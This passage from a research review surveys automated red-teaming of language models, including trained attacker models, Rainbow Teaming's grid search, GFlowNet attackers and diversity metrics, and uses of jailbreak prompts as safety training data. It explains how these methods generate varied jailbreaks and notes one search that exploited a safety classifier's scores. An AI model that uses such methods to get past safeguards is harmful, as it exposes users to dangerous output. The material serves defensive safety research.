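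Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a remedy has to reward different strategies, because varying individual words is not enough. They also suspect that a defender trained against a narrow range of attacks learns a narrow defence. Training with the larger attacker cut the success rate of attacks on the defender from 23.7% to 1.7% on the WildGuardTest benchmark, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because the team did not train a defender against more diverse attacks for comparison.

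Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss against an untrained attacker. In this experiment, also from Microsoft, an attacker and a defender trained together in three separate runs, and the attacker received a reward only for success. At each check it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava then calculated the share of the original diversity that remained:

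retention = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained)

d_b is the average embedding distance between attacks written for the same request b, and the sums run over the requests. After 24 attacker updates, retention was between 0.61 and 0.63, and the share of requests for which the first attack succeeded had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. These tests used the original defender, so changes in the trained defender did not affect the results.

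Part of the loss may be due to attack length. Trained attackers wrote longer attacks, and longer texts tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss shrank to 28–32%. This correction is rough because, in two of the runs, most of the trained attacks fell into the longest group, which had no upper limit on length.

In two runs, diversity rose 41% and 66% above its starting level before falling, so an early check would have missed the decline. Fictional or hypothetical framing also grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three rounds of generated attacks to 63% in the last three, though an embedding model assigned these labels and no person checked them.

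Near-duplicates, which Tava defined as pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95, rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. Tava did not count templates directly, and paraphrases of one template can fall below the cutoff, so the true amount of repetition could be higher.

The three runs agree closely, but they used the same 26 requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results. No run used a fixed defender, so the experiment cannot show whether training the two models together caused the loss. Earlier results against fixed targets suggest that a reward for success can cause it on its own.

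### A diversity term for a general-purpose attacker

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (April 2026) tested a diversity term on an attacker meant to handle goals it had not seen in training. The NVIDIA system takes a goal in plain language. A larger model generates specific examples of the goal and ways to disguise the request, and the software inserts one of each into the attacker's instructions, much as STAR's software did for human red-teamers.

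When trained without the diversity term, the attacker that did best on the team's validation test succeeded 85% of the time on familiar kinds of goal, up from 34% before training. On unfamiliar goals, its success rate rose only from 21% to 29%, though another version reached 38%. On average, the trained models' successful attacks were slightly less diverse than the untrained model's.

The team then rewarded the attacker for differing from a fixed set of attacks written by the untrained model. In one configuration, success fell slightly on familiar goals but rose on unfamiliar ones, and successful attacks became more diverse than the untrained model's. In another, training failed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain the failure. They gave the two rewards equal weight, and other weights might have avoided it. They also ran each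 configuration only once.

Unlike Hong's growing record, a fixed comparison set also lets the attacker reuse a template indefinitely and earn the same diversity reward every time, as long as the template is different from anything in the set.

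## Searching a grid of attack types, and training on the results

A novelty reward discourages an attacker model from repeating itself but does not identify which kinds of attack are missing. Quality-diversity search starts with a list of categories and keeps the best solution found in each, instead of one best solution overall, so a weak solution survives if its category has nothing better. For example, a recipe collection organized this way by country and course would keep the best Italian soup even if every French dessert tasted better.

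A common version is MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. It stores solutions in a grid, picks one at random, changes it slightly and works out which cell the result belongs in. The new solution goes in that cell if the cell is empty, and replaces the solution already there if the new one scores higher.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used MAP-Elites to find attack prompts. The team, mostly at Meta, crossed ten risk categories, such as fraud and self-harm, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. A language model wrote the first prompts for the resulting 100 cells. Each round of the search then had five steps:

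1. The software picked a stored prompt at random and a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose prompts worked poorly.
2. A language model rewrote the prompt twice, first to fit the destination's risk category and then to fit its attack style.
3. A filter discarded the new prompt if its BLEU similarity to the original was above 0.6.
4. The target model replied to the new prompt.
5. A judge model compared this reply with the one that the destination's current prompt had drawn. The prompt behind the more harmful reply kept the cell.

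Rewriting stored prompts saves effort, because an attack that works for one kind of crime may need only small changes to work for another. Choosing each prompt's grid cell in advance also removes the need for a classifier to sort the prompts. But the search doesn't check whether a rewritten prompt fits its cell.

### The template in the grid

Suppose the grid has a cell for direct requests for insults. All 26 versions of "Give a mean word that begins with X" fall into that cell, which keeps at most one of them. It would also keep at most one of the 260 prompts that vary both the letter and the group, although they contain about ten useful questions. Letting each cell hold several prompts would preserve more of those questions.

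The grid prevents repetition within a cell but not between cells. The filter would reject a simple change of letter, since the versions for B and C have a BLEU similarity of 0.84, measured on sequences of one to four words. But "Give a false claim that begins with B" scores only 0.41 against the original, so the same sentence frame could move into a cell for misinformation. The filter also compares each prompt only with the one it came from, so two similar rewrites of the same prompt can both enter the grid.

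When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter, effective prompts spread into several cells. The attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more repetitive, with Self-BLEU rising from 0.42 to 0.79. With the filter on, the search discarded about 24% of the rewritten prompts.

### Results from 2024

After 2,000 rounds, with GPT-4 judging the replies, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four are small models from 2023 and 2024, though the search also reached at least 90% against the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-chat. These rates cover only the prompts the search kept, so they are not directly comparable with the success rates of trained attacker models.

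The Rainbow Teaming paper also compares its search with PAIR, a method in which an attacker model keeps revising a prompt for one given goal. Both methods used the same rewriting model and 100 harmful goals. Rainbow Teaming achieved 41 of the goals with 1,000 prompts, while PAIR achieved 11 with 2,000. Rainbow Teaming's prompts were also more varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.51 compared with 0.74 for PAIR. A different classifier counted only seven goals for Rainbow Teaming and one for PAIR, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on which classifier is used.

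The search did worse than the full method when it wrote every prompt from scratch, and also when it rewrote prompts only within their own cells. A third test replaced the judge with the score of Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The prompts soon reached the maximum score, and the search almost stopped improving. These prompts did better than the originals when scored by Llama Guard but worse when scored by GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting the classifier.

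### What the list of categories leaves out

The main objection to a grid is that it finds only the combinations its designers listed. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance. Their list had no style for direct requests, so the template would have fit only if it were disguised, for example with slang. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which applies quality-diversity search to models that grade reasoning steps, likewise warns that a five-by-five grid does not cover the space of possible texts.

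Designers can easily change the categories, but somebody still has to think of the right ones. Samvelyan's team changed them for trivia questions, which it sorted by topic, length and question word, and for cybersecurity, where it crossed ten attack tactics with prompt length.

Other searches define the groups differently. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that forms groups from the text of the prompts, without a grid. This avoids a fixed list of groups, but a paraphrase of the template might count as a new one. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies and encodings, which makes its results easier for defenders to read but leaves fewer possibilities to explore.

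*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* keeps the grid and trains attackers to fill it. The researchers crossed 14 risk categories with 11 attack styles, including direct requests, which gives 154 cells. They trained four attacker models and made each responsible for some of the styles. In each training step, an attacker receives a category and a style and writes a prompt to match. Its reward is

R = P(category) × P(style) × harmfulness

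The first two factors are judge models' estimates of how likely the attack is to have the assigned category and the assigned style, so a successful attack of the wrong kind receives little reward. Every 400 steps, the software reassigns the styles based on what each attacker produces most.

The table gives the share of cells that each method filled. A later part of this section explains GFlowNet attackers.

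| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| One attacker, no diversity term | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| One GFlowNet attacker | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | 96% | 98% | 98% |

This comparison favours the new method, because the method's reward uses the same categories as the test. The gain also came from filling more cells, rather than from stronger attacks in each cell. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method's average harmfulness score per filled cell works out at 0.69, against 0.70 for the GFlowNet attacker.

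Specialising the attackers may matter less than telling them what to write. Before any reinforcement learning, an attacker trained only to follow an assigned category and style covered between 75% and 83% of the grid. Adding attackers raised coverage only slightly, from 96% with two to 98% with eight on Gemma-2-9B. The instructions seem to account for much of the coverage, as they did for the people who followed STAR's generated instructions.

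Prompts found against Gemma-2-9B also filled more of the grid on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat than the other methods' prompts did. However, the method still depends on a list to define the grid's cells, and the researchers leave tests with other lists to future work. They have therefore answered the objection that a grid is hard to fill, but not that it may have the wrong cells.

### Training a model on the grid's prompts

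Developers also want diverse attacks as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. A larger model wrote safe refusals for the prompts from 12 of the runs, and the team trained Llama 2-chat 7B on those prompts and refusals.

| Test of the target | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the three remaining runs | 92% succeed | 0.3% succeed |
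| PAIR attacks | 14% succeed | 0% succeed |
| New Rainbow Teaming search | 92% succeed | 39% succeed |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |
| School mathematics | 22.4% correct | 21.9% correct |
| General knowledge | 41.2% correct | 40.5% correct |

The first result is the least surprising, since the remaining prompts came from the same search and categories. The PAIR attacks are better evidence that the training generalised, because the target had not been trained on that method. The new search shows the limits of the training, since an attacker that could adapt to the trained model still filled more than a third of the grid with successful prompts.

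Helpfulness and general ability fell slightly, and the team suggests that mixing in ordinary helpful examples would prevent the loss in helpfulness. None of these tests focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where an overcautious model would do worst. The experiment also had no comparison group trained on the same number of repetitive attacks, so although it shows that the training data worked, it can't show that diversity was the reason.

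### Attackers that sample in proportion to reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, compared training data from several attackers. Their own attacker uses a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method that trains a model to produce each result with a probability proportional to its reward. If two prompts have rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the attacker should write the first 1.2 times as often as the second, instead of dropping the second altogether. Training minimises

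(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

Here p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, R(x) is the reward, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward over all possible prompts. The expression is zero when p(x) equals R(x)/Z, so writing a prompt either too often or too rarely counts as an error.

In practice, the reward combines harmfulness with how natural the prompt sounds, and the researchers choose how much weight each factor gets. Raising harmfulness to the tenth power turns the ratio of 1.2 into 6.2. Because the results were very sensitive to these settings, Lee's team added a second stage. They collected all the training prompts that were harmful and natural enough, then trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them all equally. Against the small model Gemma-2b-it, this raised the success rate from 12% to 85%.

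A GFlowNet samples prompts in proportion to their reward, which keeps many prompts in use but doesn't stop most of them from being the same kind. It treats each of the template's 26 versions, one per letter, as a separate prompt. If each version has the same reward as one completely different attack, the attacker should write the template 26 times out of 27.

Lee and colleagues then tested how useful the attacks were for training. They took 1,024 prompts from each of six methods, had Gemma-2b-it write refusals, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. They then attacked every copy with prompts from every method. The copy trained on prompts from the two-stage GFlowNet attacker best resisted the attacks of the other reinforcement-learning methods, and none of the other copies could withstand the GFlowNet attacks. Performance on six general tests hardly changed.

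The sets contained equal numbers of prompts, so dataset size can't explain the result, but they also differed in how effective their prompts were. The attacker with a novelty reward had found no successful prompts against this target. The attacker rewarded only for success and naturalness worked 98% of the time, but it wrote almost the same prompt repeatedly, and its prompts failed completely against nine of ten other models. The experiment shows that prompts that are both varied and effective make better training data than prompts that lack one of these qualities, but not how much variety adds when effectiveness is equal.

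### GFlowNet attackers in 2026

GFlowNet attackers can also suffer mode collapse. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the normalizing constant Z, which is hard to estimate over all possible prompts. The method instead trains on pairs of prompts, matching the ratio of their probabilities to the ratio of their rewards, so Z cancels out. It also ignores pairs whose rewards barely differ and gives no reward for gibberish. The number of unique attacks rose from 17 to 134, with a success rate of 92%.

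Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, tested the two-stage method on Gemma 3, a newer family of models. They first removed similar prompts from the attacker's starting data. The two stages then raised the success rate from 8% to 79% and lowered the average similarity between prompts from 0.62 to 0.54. English attacks found against the 4-billion-parameter model worked about as well on the 12-billion-parameter version, but Turkish attacks succeeded much less often. The team suggests this is because the Turkish attacks were more alike, although the difference in language could also explain it.

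### Retraining the target during the search

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, change the target instead of adding another diversity term. An attacker searches for weaknesses for a while, and the researchers then train the target to refuse the successful prompts. They reset the attacker, clear its memory and start again. Attacks that used to work no longer earn a reward, so the new attacker has to find different ones. Diversity levelled off within five rounds, and training the target added only about 6% to the running time.

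Training the target model on some of the attacks is a practical way to test whether the others are redundant, without a similarity score or a list of categories. If training on a few prompts from a template also makes the target refuse the rest, the rest are redundant. If the target learns to refuse to insult one group but still insults another, the prompt about the second group was worth including.

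With this method, the attacks reached 6 of the 11 hazard categories used by a safety classifier. Earlier methods each converged on one category, which was privacy for the ordinary GFlowNet attacker. The published examples make some of the new categories look less impressive. One prompt counted as an attack is a question about the standard treatment for tetanus, which the classifier placed under specialised advice. Training a model to refuse that question would make it less useful, and the team's six tests of general ability would probably not detect the change.

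Yun and colleagues again trained targets on 1,024 prompts from each method, and gave all the reinforcement-learning attackers the same number of attempts. On average over four models, targets trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts blocked 72% of the new method's attacks. Targets trained on the new method's prompts blocked 99.8% of the ordinary GFlowNet attacks. They also blocked 99.3% of the prompts from an attacker with a novelty reward, compared with 83.6% for targets trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts, though the lower figure varied widely between runs.

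The wider range of attacks is a plausible reason for the better defence. The number of prompts was equal, and stronger attacks do not easily explain the advantage, because before any safety training the new method's prompts succeeded only 89% of the time, compared with about 97% for the ordinary GFlowNet prompts. But the later prompts also came from searches against targets that had already learned to refuse the easy ones, so they may have been more useful for training because they were harder.

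Defending a model against nearly all stored prompts is also easier than defending it against a new attacker. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), researchers trained Llama3-8b on the previous round's attacks and then attacked it again, over several rounds. The attack success rate stayed high, which is consistent with the 39% in Rainbow Teaming's second search.

### Separating diversity from other causes

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested datasets more directly. They generated 26,311 harmful requests by having a model write in the voices of many different characters, then disguised some of the requests with six families of attack methods. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the 18,773 examples of the disguised version made it safer, on average, than training it on any of six existing datasets, including Anthropic's crowdsourced data.

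The table below compares some of the datasets. Evenness measures how evenly the requests are spread over 100 kinds of harmful intent, and is calculated from the published entropy figures with the formula given earlier. For *TRIDENT*, it is measured on the requests before the team disguised them. The other columns give attack success rates on three sets of test prompts after training.

| Training data | Evenness | HarmBench | XSTest | AdvBench |
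|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19% | 41% | 44% |
| IBM's AttaQ | 0.76 | 1% | 16% | 19% |
| Anthropic's crowdsourced data | 0.83 | 7% | 35% | 46% |
| WildBreak | 0.83 | 9% | 8% | 14% |
| *TRIDENT* | 0.93 | 2% | 3% | 9% |

An even spread of intents does not by itself predict the results. AttaQ, the IBM test set built partly from Anthropic's crowdsourced data, has the least even spread but outperforms the full Anthropic dataset on all three tests. WildBreak and the Anthropic dataset are equally even, yet their results on AdvBench differ greatly. WildBreak contains many more disguised attacks, which may help. The Anthropic dataset also has varied wording, with one of the lowest Self-BLEU scores in the comparison (0.04), but this did not make it good training data either.

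The datasets also differ in size and in how they were built, which could matter. GPT-4o-mini wrote the refusals for *TRIDENT* from detailed safety instructions. The team kept a disguised request only if it got past Llama-3.1-8B, the model the team later trained, so the data targeted that model's weaknesses.

To separate these causes, Wu and colleagues varied the diversity of wording, intent and attack method one at a time, keeping the other two as constant as possible. They found that each contributed substantially to safety. This is more direct evidence that diversity improves safety than a comparison of whole datasets or attackers, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model.
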